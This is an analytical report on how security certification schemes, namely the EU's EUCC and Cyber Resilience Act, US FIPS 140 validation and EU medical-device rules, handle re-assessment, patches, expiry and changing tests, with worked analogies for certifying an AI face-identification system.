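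A pass therefore depends partly on an estimate of how hard certain attacks are, and the estimate can go out of date even if nobody discovers a new flaw. An attack that needs a specialist laboratory this year may need only cheap equipment in three years.

### What a buyer can check

The holder of a certificate must ensure that products sold under it are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. ENISA's public register must show which versions each certificate covers.

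The certification body decides how long a certificate is valid, up to five years unless the national authority for cybersecurity certification approves a longer period. If the maker puts the scheme's label on the product, it must add a QR code that links to a website showing whether the certificate is valid, what the evaluation covered and, where relevant, the certificate's history. Unlike a printed label, the website can be updated the day after a laboratory finds a problem. If a certificate expires or the certification body suspends or withdraws it, the maker must immediately stop advertising the product as certified.

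### When the attacks change and the product does not

Annex IV of the regulation covers the period after certification, starting with re-assessment, the procedure for an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed. The certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment at any time to confirm that the product resists current attacks. The holder can also ask for a review in the nine months before the certificate expires. The certification body may open a review itself for a justified reason, and the national authority can request a re-assessment of products it has picked for a check.

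The laboratory that did the previous evaluation also does the re-assessment and reuses all results that still apply. It concentrates on the vulnerability analysis, because that is the part new attacks affect. It also gathers new evidence that the maker's development environment is still secure. It can usually reuse the results from tests of ordinary functions, since a new attack does not change how the product works in normal use.

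The EU scheme draws on international rules for this work, which the board that maintains the Common Criteria (CCDB) set out in *Assurance Continuity* (2021). The evaluators start from their old list of possible vulnerabilities. They rate the attacks again, because methods improve, and may run new tests on weaknesses they had judged too hard to exploit. They then search public sources for vulnerabilities that were unknown during the original evaluation. Finally, they decide whether the product still reaches the level it originally claimed.

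Under these international rules, a re-assessment keeps the original security target. It covers new ways of carrying out the threats named there, but no new threats. Suppose the target for a payment terminal includes protecting the PIN against somebody who opens the case. The re-assessment would cover a new way of opening the case without setting off the alarm, but not a hidden camera above the keypad if the target never mentioned cameras.

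### When the maker changes the product

The next part of Annex IV covers changes to the product. The maker sends the certification body a report on what it changed and how each change affects the security evidence. The body then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme in December 2025, defines a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance expressed by the certificate, and a major change as one that may. The size of a change matters less than its effect, since a maker could rewrite large parts of a product without touching anything the laboratory relied on, or undermine the whole evaluation by altering a few lines of code. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025), published two days after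 the Commission adopted the amendment, gives practical examples to help makers and certification bodies tell the two apart.

After a minor change, the certificate stays in place and the certification body adds a maintenance report, which ENISA publishes. After a major change, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, again reusing results that still apply, and the changed product needs a new certificate. Unlike this distinction between minor and major changes, the AI Act's test for a substantial modification also depends on whether the provider planned the change in the first assessment.

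Buyers can easily misread a maintenance report. It confirms that the maker's changes did no harm, but CCDB warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. A product with a maintenance report from last month may therefore rely on a vulnerability analysis from four years ago. Annex IV sets no time limit on maintenance, but the international rules generally allow it for only two years after certification, which reduces this risk. The national scheme can change that period.

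### Security patches

If a maker had to wait for a laboratory before fixing a security hole, customers would stay exposed. Annex IV therefore allows the maker to have its patching process certified together with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as described and that the maker has followed the process. The maker can later apply patches under this process, and must take the next step within five working days.

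| What the patch concerns | What the maker does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the certified part of the product | Reports the patch to the certification body | None |
| A minor change defined in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on a new version of the certificate |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may distribute it meanwhile | The certification body starts the certification work |

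For critical vulnerabilities, the scheme allows customers to run patched software before a laboratory has checked it. That seems a sensible tradeoff, because attackers may already be exploiting the vulnerability, while a faulty patch is only a possibility. A patch for a less serious vulnerability goes through an ordinary review if it involves a major change.

### What can happen to the certificate

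A review can end in several ways under Article 13. The 2025 amendment made clear which of them follow from a re-assessment:

| Situation | What the certification body does |
|---|---|
| The product passes the re-assessment | Confirms the certificate, or replaces it with one that has the same scope and runs longer |
| The product fails the re-assessment | Withdraws the certificate, and may issue a new one with a different scope |
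| The maker still has to fix a problem | May suspend the certificate for up to 42 days |

The national authority can extend a suspension to a total of one year. A suspended certificate remains legally valid, but the maker has to stop advertising it, tell its customers about the suspension and publish the reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. If another EU law accepts the EUCC certificate as grounds for presuming conformity, the authority that enforces that law must also be told about the suspension.

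Changing the certificate's scope gives the certification body an option between a full pass and the loss of the certificate. It might certify only the parts of a product that the new attack does not reach. Buyers who need only those parts could then keep relying on the certificate.

The international rules, unlike the EU scheme, let the maker choose whether the evaluators' report becomes public. If a product fails the retest and the maker allows publication, the certificate keeps its original expiry date, but the product's lower level of resistance must also be made public. If the maker keeps that report private, the certificate is no longer valid. After a pass, the certificate is extended only if the report is published. Makers therefore have a reason to publish both good and bad results, but a buyer who sees only the still-valid certificate or only the bad result could be misled.

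Under the EU scheme, a maker that learns of a possible vulnerability must also analyse its effect on the certified product, even if no re-assessment is under way. If the vulnerability probably affects conformity, the maker must report it to the certification body or the national authority. The certification body must withdraw the certificate if the maker cannot repair the flaw and an attacker of the strength assumed in the certification could exploit it. If another certified product is built on the affected one, the holder of that product's certificate must also be told. For example, a maker of passport software needs to know about a flaw in the underlying chip.

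### How the scheme updates its own tests

The Common Criteria are too general to specify exactly how a laboratory should attack a smart card. The scheme's "state-of-the-art documents" contain more specific methods, and annexes to the regulation list these documents by title and version number. One of them explains how to rate attacks on smart cards, and the 2025 amendment replaced version 1.2 of that document with version 2.

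This makes "state of the art" much more definite than it is in the AI Act, because a maker of smart cards can look up the title, version and date.

The 2025 amendment also changed the rules for evaluations already under way. Until then, a new version applied from a set date, apparently even to products halfway through evaluation, which the Commission concluded could disrupt evaluations and delay certificates. Under the revised Article 48, a new version applies to certifications, re-assessments and re-evaluations that begin on or after its application date. A smart card evaluation that started on 28 December 2025 could finish with version 1.2 of the attack-rating document, while one that started the next day had to use version 2.

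Existing certificates stay in force when a test changes, but a later re-assessment has to use the current version. No single date ends every certificate based on an old test, whereas the US scheme for cryptographic modules can set such a date.

The Commission can set different dates where the general rule would cause trouble. When it moved chips to the newest Common Criteria, some of their protection profiles were not ready. For two of these profiles, it allowed evaluations begun before 1 October 2026 to use an interim document. A third profile already had an updated version, so its cut-off was earlier, on 29 December 2025.

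The scheme uses the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, but certification bodies may issue certificates under the older version 3.1 until 31 December 2027. This deadline applies to the date of issue. If a maker begins an evaluation under version 3.1 in 2027 and the laboratory finishes in January 2028, the certificate can no longer be issued under that version, even though the maker followed the rules in force when it applied. A certificate issued just before the deadline could still be valid until the end of 2032, ten years after the newer edition appeared.

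ENISA strongly recommends that laboratories use the latest endorsed drafts on attack ratings straight away, before the law requires it, because the Common Criteria call for the most recent methods. The group of national authorities that helps to run the scheme endorses these drafts before the Commission adds them to the regulation. Using them early keeps the tests current, but a maker may face a method that isn't yet binding. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* labels each document "draft" or "final", so makers can see which changes are coming. Publishing the drafts makes early use fairer, provided makers have enough time to react.

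Amendments updated these documents in December 2024 and December 2025. At that pace, the Commission could keep up with a test suite revised every eighteen months. In January 2026 it proposed a new Cybersecurity Act, which would speed up the adoption and maintenance of certification schemes, according to Viou (2026) in *EUCC*.

### How often anyone retests

The scheme largely leaves it to certificate holders to request a re-assessment. Makers that expect to pass have good reason to ask, because success can earn them a longer certificate, but those that expect to fail may prefer to wait until the certificate expires.

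Article 25 provides a partial remedy. Each year, national authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates, chosen according to risk, and can order a re-assessment of the products they select. If they sampled the minimum 4% at random and independently each year, a five-year certificate would have about an 18% chance of being selected during its life (1 − 0.96⁵). Riskier products should have a higher chance, but selected products undergo new attack tests only if the authority asks for them.

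ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed only 99 certificates in August 2026, so a 4% sample would cover about four. The oldest certificates date from 2025, and those issued for the full five years will not expire until 2030, so it is too early to know how often authorities will order re-assessments or how many products will fail. Annex IV sets no deadline for completing a re-assessment, so a maker cannot tell from the rules how long its certificate might remain in doubt.

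Other Common Criteria schemes use shorter periods. The sec-certs *Common Criteria* database lists a five-year French certificate for passport software and a two-year US certificate for Juniper network equipment, both starting on 1 June 2026. A shorter period guarantees an earlier review of the product, but the maker has to pay for it even if no new attack has appeared.

The EUCLEAK flaw shows why authorities need a way to act between scheduled checks. In cryptographic software from the chipmaker Infineon, tiny differences in how long a calculation took could reveal a secret key. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. When the security researcher Thomas Roche described the attack in September 2024, the products had not changed, but evaluators now knew they were vulnerable.

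Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. These certificates belong to the older German scheme, but the case would raise the same issues under the EUCC. They cover only chips with the new software. Customers with the old version could update some products but had to manage the risk in others. The attack needed physical access and expensive equipment, so the danger varied greatly with how people used the chips. The new certificates helped later buyers immediately, but to help customers already using the chips, the maker had to reach them through a long supply chain.

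### The Cyber Resilience Act: duties without a new assessment

Most digital products have no Common Criteria certificate. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements in general, such as internet-connected cameras and household robots. Most of it will apply from 11 December 2027.

Under the Act, a product's conformity is judged when it goes on the market. By then, the manufacturer must have designed, developed and produced it in line with the essential cybersecurity requirements, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024). One of these, which applies depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment, is that the product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability discovered later doesn't mean the product failed this requirement when it went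 on the market.

For a declared support period, the manufacturer then has to update its risk assessment as appropriate, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute security updates. The Act therefore requires manufacturers to respond to new attacks, but only a substantial modification of the product reopens the conformity assessment, as under the AI Act.

Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They apply when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability or when a severe incident affects the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the deadlines:

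- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notification for an incident

Manufacturers report through a single platform, which passes each report to the national cybersecurity teams concerned and to ENISA. The platform was live by mid-September, according to Markovic (2026), *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

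A new laboratory test would not normally start any of these deadlines. If researchers publish a way to break into a camera, the manufacturer has to handle the vulnerability but need not report it to the authorities until it learns that criminals are using the method. Authorities therefore receive evidence of real harm quickly, but may not learn through this channel about dangers demonstrated only in a laboratory.

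### Should new threats reopen conformity?

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that the Cyber Resilience Act relies on an outdated picture of attackers. The Act assumes, among other things, that a product's exploitable flaws are more or less knowable when it goes on sale, and that manufacturers can repair new ones before attackers use them. AI agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities undermine both assumptions. A camera with no known flaws on the day of its assessment may be easy to break into a week later, even though its software hasn't changed.

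The paper's main historical evidence is 3,549 vulnerabilities paired with exploits (working methods of attack). The median time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures may exaggerate the fall. If the years refer to when each vulnerability was disclosed, the 2025 figure may omit slow exploits that have not yet appeared. But the share of exploits that appeared on or before the day of disclosure also rose, from 19% to 54%, and the paper reports a similar trend in the EU's vulnerability database. Manufacturers clearly have less time than the traditional schedule of periodic updates assumed.

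Mayoral-Vilches proposes three changes to how the Act treats conformity. Part of the assessment would become continuous or periodic. Assessors would judge products against a published, regularly updated description of what attackers can do. And a material shift in the threat environment would reopen the question of whether a product conforms, even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

The proposal closes a gap, but a smaller one than the paper suggests, because a manufacturer that ignores a new attack during the support period may already be breaking its duty to handle vulnerabilities. Reopening conformity would add a new formal judgement on the whole product, and the value of that judgement depends on who makes it. Self-assessment is the default under the Act, so in many cases the company that failed to notice a problem would be the one reassessing its product.

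"Material shift" would also need a much more precise definition. New attack tools appear constantly, and one of them may affect thousands of products. If each manufacturer decides whether a shift is material, few may find that it is. If an authority decides, it could reopen thousands of assessments at once, far more than laboratories could handle. Manufacturers would also have trouble planning because they could not know how long an assessment would stay valid.

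The paper's most far-reaching proposal is its remedy, a defensive AI agent that runs continuously and keeps testing the product. In its experiments, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its goals against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% once a defensive system was running. Against a robot lawnmower, the figure fell from 75% to 8%. These are large effects, but they come from controlled tests on two robots, and the defensive system is the kind of system the author's company, Alias Robotics, works on. The results support using such defences but do not show that conformity has to depend on them, or that they would work as well on other products.

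A certificate stating that a product is under continuous defence would also show buyers only that a defender was running, not how well the product resisted attack. The paper acknowledges that people would have to supervise the defensive agent, that attackers could target the agent itself, and that small manufacturers would face extra costs.

The EUCC already has limited versions of the ideas on attackers and reopening. Its documents on attack ratings, which carry version numbers and application dates, describe what attackers can do, and the scheme can re-assess unchanged products against new threats. Lawmakers could adapt this for the Cyber Resilience Act by having an authority name a new attack, identify the product categories it affects and set a deadline. Only the vulnerability analysis would have to be redone, and only for products that need an outside assessor. This would avoid a general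 reopening of assessments, although the authority would still have to decide quickly which attacks to name.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Common Criteria evaluators usually look for distinct flaws, such as a faulty calculation in a chip's software, which an engineer can often repair once it is found. An AI system that misses a quarter of the newest manipulated images may have no single fault behind those misses. Retraining can lower the miss rate but will probably not bring it to zero.

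The rule on vulnerabilities that cannot be repaired would therefore be too strict for many AI systems. If every manipulated image that fooled a system counted as an exploitable flaw, and retraining could not remove them all, the certification body would have to withdraw nearly every certificate. An AI scheme needs someone to set an acceptable error rate. But a rate can hide the kind of weakness that Common Criteria evaluators look for. A system that detects 97% of manipulated images offers little protection if an attacker can easily find a method that works and reuse it.

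With ordinary software, a laboratory can often check that a patch affects only one component, but retraining a model can alter its answers to any image, including those it used to get right. Most retraining would probably count as a major change, and a minor one would be difficult to define in advance. The laboratory also couldn't safely reuse old results for the new model without rerunning at least a sample of the old tests.

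The requirement that products be strictly identical also needs adapting for AI systems. A chip leaves the factory with a fixed design and a software version that the buyer can look up, but a provider that runs an AI system on its own servers can change it without the customer noticing. An outsider would need some way to check that the provider was still running the certified configuration.

The procedure for retesting an unchanged product carries over to AI systems much better. A laboratory can run new attacks on a system and keep its earlier results, as long as the system has not changed and the old test items are still valid.

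### The example system under the EUCC rules

Suppose a scheme modelled on the EUCC certifies the face-identification system for five years in January 2028, and version 2 of the test suite applies from July 2029. A competitor that applied a week before version 2 took effect may finish its evaluation under version 1. The system's existing certificate also stays valid, possibly until January 2033. If its provider asks for a re-assessment, or the national authority orders one, the laboratory has to use version 2. It can reuse the result on the 240 retained images and run only the 160 new ones. The combined score of 352 is 28 short of the pass mark, so the certification body withdraws the certificate. It might issue a new one limited to the older kinds of manipulation, and a buyer who scanned the QR code would see the change.

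The outcome also depends on how the provider worded its security target. If it claimed resistance to manipulated images in general, the new manipulations are new ways of carrying out a known threat. If it claimed resistance only to the kinds in version 1, the new kinds fall outside the re-assessment, and the system could keep its certificate despite missing 41 of the 160 new images.

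## US validation of cryptographic modules: retiring a generation of certificates on one date

The US government's programme for encryption products, unlike the EUCC, can end all certificates based on an old test at once. It announced six years ahead that 21 September 2026 would be the last day for every certificate under its old standard, FIPS 140-2. Two months before that deadline, about 500 modules were still waiting for a certificate under the new standard.

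### What a validation covers

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, makes digital signatures and handles keys. It may be a whole product, such as a smart card, or a software library inside many other products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that checks modules against FIPS 140, a US federal standard. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the programme's staff review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. NIST calls this "validation", but in ISO's vocabulary it is certification.

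According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a US agency that requires encryption for its data must use a validated module. NIST regards data encrypted in any other way as unprotected.

The laboratory tests the encryption algorithms by comparing the module's outputs with known correct answers. It also checks features such as self-tests, user roles and physical protection against the requirements for one of four security levels. In the algorithm tests, every answer must be correct; a pass mark such as 95% would not work, because an encryption algorithm that was right 97% of the time would be broken.

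A full validation lasts five years and names the exact version and the operating environments that the laboratory tested. The Go Cryptographic Module's validation, for example, runs until 12 November 2031. Its entry in the database of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* includes a caveat that the validation gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. A product that contains a validated module is not itself validated, and NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. A maker can call a product "FIPS 140-3 compliant" without an outside test, since the phrase means only that the maker believes the product meets the standard.

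### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened under the schedule |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 took effect |
| 22 September 2020 | The programme began accepting modules for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2021 | The programme stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2, except from makers that already had a laboratory contract and an extension |
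| 1 April 2022 | The exceptions ended |
| 22 September 2026 | All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates are on the historical list |

The final date was already on the programme's website in September 2020, as an archived copy of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) shows. After April 2022, vendors could still make limited updates to a FIPS 140-2 certificate but could not extend it.

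The common date cut some certificates short. A FIPS 140-2 certificate lasted for five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first. If a maker submitted its module in March 2022 and received the certificate a year later, the certificate would have lasted only three and a half years.

NIST describes few major technical changes in the new standard. FIPS 140-3 mostly refers to two international standards instead of setting out its own requirements. This changed the programme's procedures more than the level of security. Losing active status in September therefore did not make a module less secure, and a long transition did little harm.

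The programme appears to have kept to the date. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 21 September and updated two days later, describes the certificates as moving to the historical list on the 21st. NIST's schedule does not give the number affected. In April 2026 the programme had over 1,000 active modules across the two standards. In July, FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, counted 614 full certifications under FIPS 140-3. The difference suggests that around 400 certificates moved, but this estimate is rough because the first figure is a round number and may include temporary FIPS 140-3 certificates.

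### What "historical" means

Historical status restricts a module less than revocation does. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, agencies should not put a historical module into a new system, but they can buy it for an existing one. They can also keep using it if they judge the risk acceptable. If NIST revokes a certificate, nobody can use it to show compliance, and agencies may no longer use the module.

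This intermediate status avoids much of the harm from ending certificates on the same date. In the bicycle lock example, shops could no longer sell the old lock to new customers, but owners could keep theirs. NIST advised agencies to continue using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements became available.

The label can mislead buyers because it does not show whether a module is weak or merely old. A module can become historical because its certificate has reached its end date, because it uses an algorithm that NIST no longer approves, or because it depends on another module that has become historical.

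The programme had retired certificates in groups before. On 1 February 2017, it moved all entries under the still older FIPS 140-1 to the historical list, following a policy NIST had announced in 2015. Many more modules followed on 1 July 2022, after NIST revised its rules on how two parties agree on a secret key. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) traces that change to an announcement in 2017 and new requirements in April 2018.

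For changes of this kind, NIST sets a last date for submitting new modules that use the old algorithm and decides separately what happens to existing certificates. The last date for new modules using the old key-agreement methods was 31 December 2020, and existing certificates became historical eighteen months later. The last date was the same for new modules using certain older RSA methods for sending keys, but existing certificates did not become historical. An AI scheme could likewise require new products to pass the latest test soon after it appears and end older certificates only where the risk justifies it.

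### The queue before the deadline

NIST was already reporting a significant backlog in September 2020, when the programme began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3. In 2024 the programme introduced a temporary shortcut to reduce the backlog.

The shortcut was interim validation, which began in June 2024 for modules submitted before 2024. The programme relied more on the laboratory's work and checked less itself. In return, the certificate lasted two years instead of five. Corsec, a consultancy that helps makers through the process, reports in *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* that a change to the terms in May 2024 let makers decline and wait for a full review. atsec, a testing laboratory, describes these certificates in *Final call to submit for interim validation* as giving reduced assurance and gives the deadline for submissions as 1 December 2024.

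Interim validation got products to buyers sooner but postponed some of the work. A maker that wants the full five years must send NIST a further submission, and the certificate becomes historical if this does not arrive before the two years are up. The first interim certificates ran out in June 2026, so their makers needed reviewers at about the same time as makers replacing FIPS 140-2 modules.

In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. The number in testing had grown slightly, from 218 on 10 February (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, 2026) to 233 on 9 June (a later sec-certs snapshot). Some of these modules were new products rather than replacements, so the figures do not show how many makers missed the deadline.

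The programme could not have cleared the queue in time. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December. If that figure is comparable with FedRAMP's 614 five months earlier, the programme issued about 240 certificates in that time, or 48 a month. At that pace, the 285 modules already under review in July would have taken about six months, but the deadline was two months away. The true pace may have been slower, since Hurst's count may include interim certificates.

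Software already runs the algorithm tests, and NIST expected automatic processing of submissions in a standard format to shorten the queue. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a wider automation project with companies including Cisco and Amazon Web Services. The project was a response to waits of months or possibly years, according to atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024). Programme staff, laboratories and module makers planned to discuss how language models might change the review of modules at a meeting in October 2026 (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *Join wolfSSL at FIPS ‘n’ Chips 2026, October 26-27 in Austin, Texas!*). Known-answer tests are easy to automate, but reviewers must also judge whether a laboratory's account of a module's design is convincing, which is probably harder for software to do.

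### What a fixed date requires

A maker can learn from a published end date when its old certificate will stop counting, but not when a new one will arrive. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.5 in April 2025 and received a certificate for its 3.5 module in November 2026, about 19 months later. A module on the same schedule would have had to be finished by February 2025 to be certified by the September 2026 deadline.

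Other companies then need time to put the validated library into their own products. Hurst points out that a manufacturer may have built the library into its software in a way that prevents customers from updating it separately. An agency using that product has to wait for the laboratory, the programme's reviewers and the manufacturer, none of which it controls.

FedRAMP described three options for cloud providers affected by the deadline. They could switch to another module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep their module with its historical certificate, or move to a new module that was still awaiting validation. Providers that chose either of the last two had to record the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP declined to recommend one, so each provider had to decide whether an older module with a historical certificate was safer than a newer one with no certificate yet.

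The programme treats makers awaiting review more generously when it withdraws an algorithm than it did when it retired FIPS 140-2. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a maker that submits a compliant update before the deadline normally keeps its existing certificate active until the review is finished, even if that is months after the deadline. The programme can refuse this extension if the old algorithm poses an unacceptable security risk. The FIPS 140-2 schedule had no such exception, although the move to FIPS 140-3 involved few major technical changes and an extension would probably have been low-risk.

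An AI scheme with a common end date would therefore have to plan for its laboratories' capacity. Suppose 600 systems hold certificates based on an old test and the laboratories can examine 50 systems a month. Retesting them all would take at least a year, even if applications arrived evenly and no new products needed testing, and many providers would apply near the deadline. Europe has had a similar problem with medical devices because it had too few notified bodies. A longer notice period reduces the pressure on laboratories, but six years would be far too long if the old test missed attacks already in use.

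### When a security fix creates an unvalidated version

A certificate covers a named version, so if a maker fixes a security hole, the fixed version is not covered. The manual describes several ways to add a changed version to a certificate or certify it again. These often involve regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before.

| Change to the module | What the laboratory does | Newer guidance applies | Effect on the certificate |
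|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not affect security | Checks that this is true and tests what the change touches | No | Same certificate and end date |
| Repair of a publicly listed vulnerability | Confirms that the maker changed nothing else and runs selected regression tests | Generally no | Same certificate and end date, usually without the old version |
| Less than 30% of the security features | Tests the affected parts and runs all regression tests | Yes | New certificate and end date |
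| A larger change | Tests the whole module | Yes | New certificate and end date |

The laboratory calculates the 30% separately for several groups of features. For example, changing two of a module's ten approved security services counts as a 20% change in that group.

Unlike a provider that retrains an AI system under the AI Act, the maker of a cryptographic module can fix a vulnerability without meeting most of the guidance published since the module was first submitted. This removes one reason to delay the repair. Once the programme approves the repair, the vulnerable version normally loses its validation, so agencies have a reason to install the update. The programme can also revoke the certificate of a maker that ignores relevant vulnerabilities.

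A fix still has to be approved after it is released. Until then, an agency can run either the validated version, which has a known vulnerability, or the repaired version, which the rules treat as providing no protection. The programme puts repairs in a separate queue that should move faster than the one for new modules. The EUCC goes further for critical vulnerabilities by letting makers distribute a patch before a laboratory has checked it.

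New protections can be slow to arrive for the same reason. OpenSSL 3.5 added two algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Hurst notes that browsers already use post-quantum methods to establish keys, but only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm in December 2026. Agencies limited to validated encryption therefore have far fewer post-quantum products to choose from than ordinary users.

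A maker can also use the route for changes below 30% when it has changed nothing. It can have the same module checked against current guidance and receive a new end date. This is effectively a re-assessment that the maker can choose to request.

### The example system under a common end date

Suppose a similar programme certifies the face-identification system for five years in January 2028. When version 2 of the test suite appears in July 2029, the programme announces that all version 1 certificates will become historical on 1 January 2032. The system scores only 88% on version 2, but its certificate stays active until that date, a year before it would have expired. The same would happen to a system that scored 99% on version 2 but had no new certificate yet. Public agencies could keep using the system where they already had it, but should not choose it for new installations. To return to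 the active list, the provider would have to raise the system's score from 352 images to at least 380. If certification took 19 months, as it did for OpenSSL, the improved system would have to be ready by June 2030 to avoid a gap.

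## EU medical devices: from a five-year certificate to periodic review

The EU has also been short of reviewers for medical devices for years. Certificates last at most five years, and notified bodies have to renew every one. In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the general expiry date. Notified bodies would instead review certificates periodically, in proportion to the risk.

### What the present rules require

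The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products from wheelchairs to pacemakers, including software that helps doctors diagnose patients. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, but devices in the higher classes need an assessment by a notified body. A separate regulation sets similar rules for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

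The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper published with the proposal, describes several kinds of regular check that follow a first certificate. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system every year. For devices in the middle risk classes, it also reviews a sample of the technical files each year, covering the whole range of devices by the time the certificate expires. It must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

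The manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data on its devices in use (post-market clinical follow-up) and write periodic safety reports. These reports summarise the monitoring data, the balance of benefits and risks, and sales and usage, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. They are due every year for class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for class IIa devices.

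The notified body has to re-certify before the five years are up. Re-certifying a quality management system involves another audit, which costs about €20,000 for a very small manufacturer and €100,000 for a very large one. To re-certify a particular device, the body reviews the technical file again.

Somebody from outside therefore visits these manufacturers every year, unlike providers that use the AI Act's internal control.

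### How new knowledge can count against an unchanged device

Annex I of the Regulation requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The AI Act uses the same phrase, but in medicine it covers competing devices and treatments as well as methods of testing.

Suppose an AI system finds 90% of a certain kind of tumour on scans in 2026, when doctors working alone find 85%. By 2031, the system still finds 90%, but most competing systems find 97%. A hospital that uses it instead of one of those systems misses seven more tumours in every hundred. A notified body could reasonably decide that this risk is no longer acceptable.

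Such a decision is most likely at renewal. To renew a certificate for a particular device, the manufacturer must submit a summary of changes and scientific findings. Annex VII of the Regulation requires this summary to cover several items, including new harmonised standards, changes in medical, scientific and technical knowledge, and, expressly, changes in test methods. The manufacturer must therefore tell the notified body about a relevant new test even if the device has not changed. The AI Act's article on renewing certificates contains no such list.

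Having to tell the notified body about a new test is less demanding than having to pass it, because the manufacturer can argue that the old test is still adequate or that the difference does not matter to patients. Whether such an argument succeeds depends on the notified body. The complaint in Quality Digest that assessors took "state of the art" to mean "latest standard" suggests that some bodies leave little room for argument.

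### When the manufacturer changes the device

Under the Regulation, changes to an individually certified device need approval from the notified body that certified it if they could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions for use. Manufacturers can make smaller changes without approval, though they have to report some of them. After a major change, the notified body decides whether the device needs further assessment or an updated certificate.

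The European Commission concedes that there are no agreed criteria for what makes a change substantial. Notified bodies therefore decide similar cases differently, and manufacturers submit changes that do not need review.

Notified bodies charge on average about €17,500 to review a change to the quality management system and €52,500 to review a change to a technical file. A company that retrained its diagnostic software four times a year would pay about €210,000 in fees if every retraining counted as a major change to the technical file. Many companies would combine their improvements into one large update or postpone them, and patients would get the older version in the meantime.

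### Too few notified bodies, and deadlines that moved

Devices certified under the earlier directives need a new certificate under the Regulation. The old certificates were to end by May 2024, but notified bodies could not have replaced them all by then, and hospitals might have run short of devices. So in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. It also extended the deadlines for in vitro diagnostics in 2022 and 2024, and they now fall between December 2027 and December 2029.

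The extension applies only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer does not significantly change the device's design or intended purpose. Like the AI Act's exemption for older systems, this gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid significant changes. If the conditions are met, a certificate issued in late 2018 for a medium-risk device can stay in force for ten years, twice the normal maximum.

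Fixed renewals will keep notified bodies busy after the transition too. The European Commission expects about 15,400 certificates to need regular surveillance audits. If each certificate lasts five years, notified bodies will handle about 3,100 renewals a year, on top of some 5,500 applications a year for new and modified devices. The work won't be spread evenly. Many manufacturers will probably get their new certificates shortly before the deadlines in 2027 and 2028, which would put a large share of the renewals in 2032 and 2033.

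A shortage of reviewers is part of the problem. Notified bodies also report that applications are often incomplete, so the same file goes back and forth several times.

### What the Commission proposed

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (COM(2025) 1023), certificates would normally have no end date. A notified body could still set one if it had good grounds, and the certificate would then show the date, as the UK government explains. The body could also suspend or withdraw a certificate, or impose conditions such as a narrower intended purpose.

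Several other checks would become less frequent:

| Check | Now | Under the proposal | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of technical files after certification | A sample every year | Only when there is a specific reason | €1.1 billion |
| Major changes to a device | One approval for each change | No further approval for changes within an agreed plan | €478 million |
| Renewal | Re-certification at least every five years | Periodic review without a new certificate | €227 million |
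| Audits of the manufacturer | Every year | Every two years if the record is good | €64 million |
| Unannounced audits | At least one in five years | Only when there is a specific reason | €63 million |
| Safety reports for classes IIb and III | Every year | After the first year, then every two years | €54 million (all classes) |

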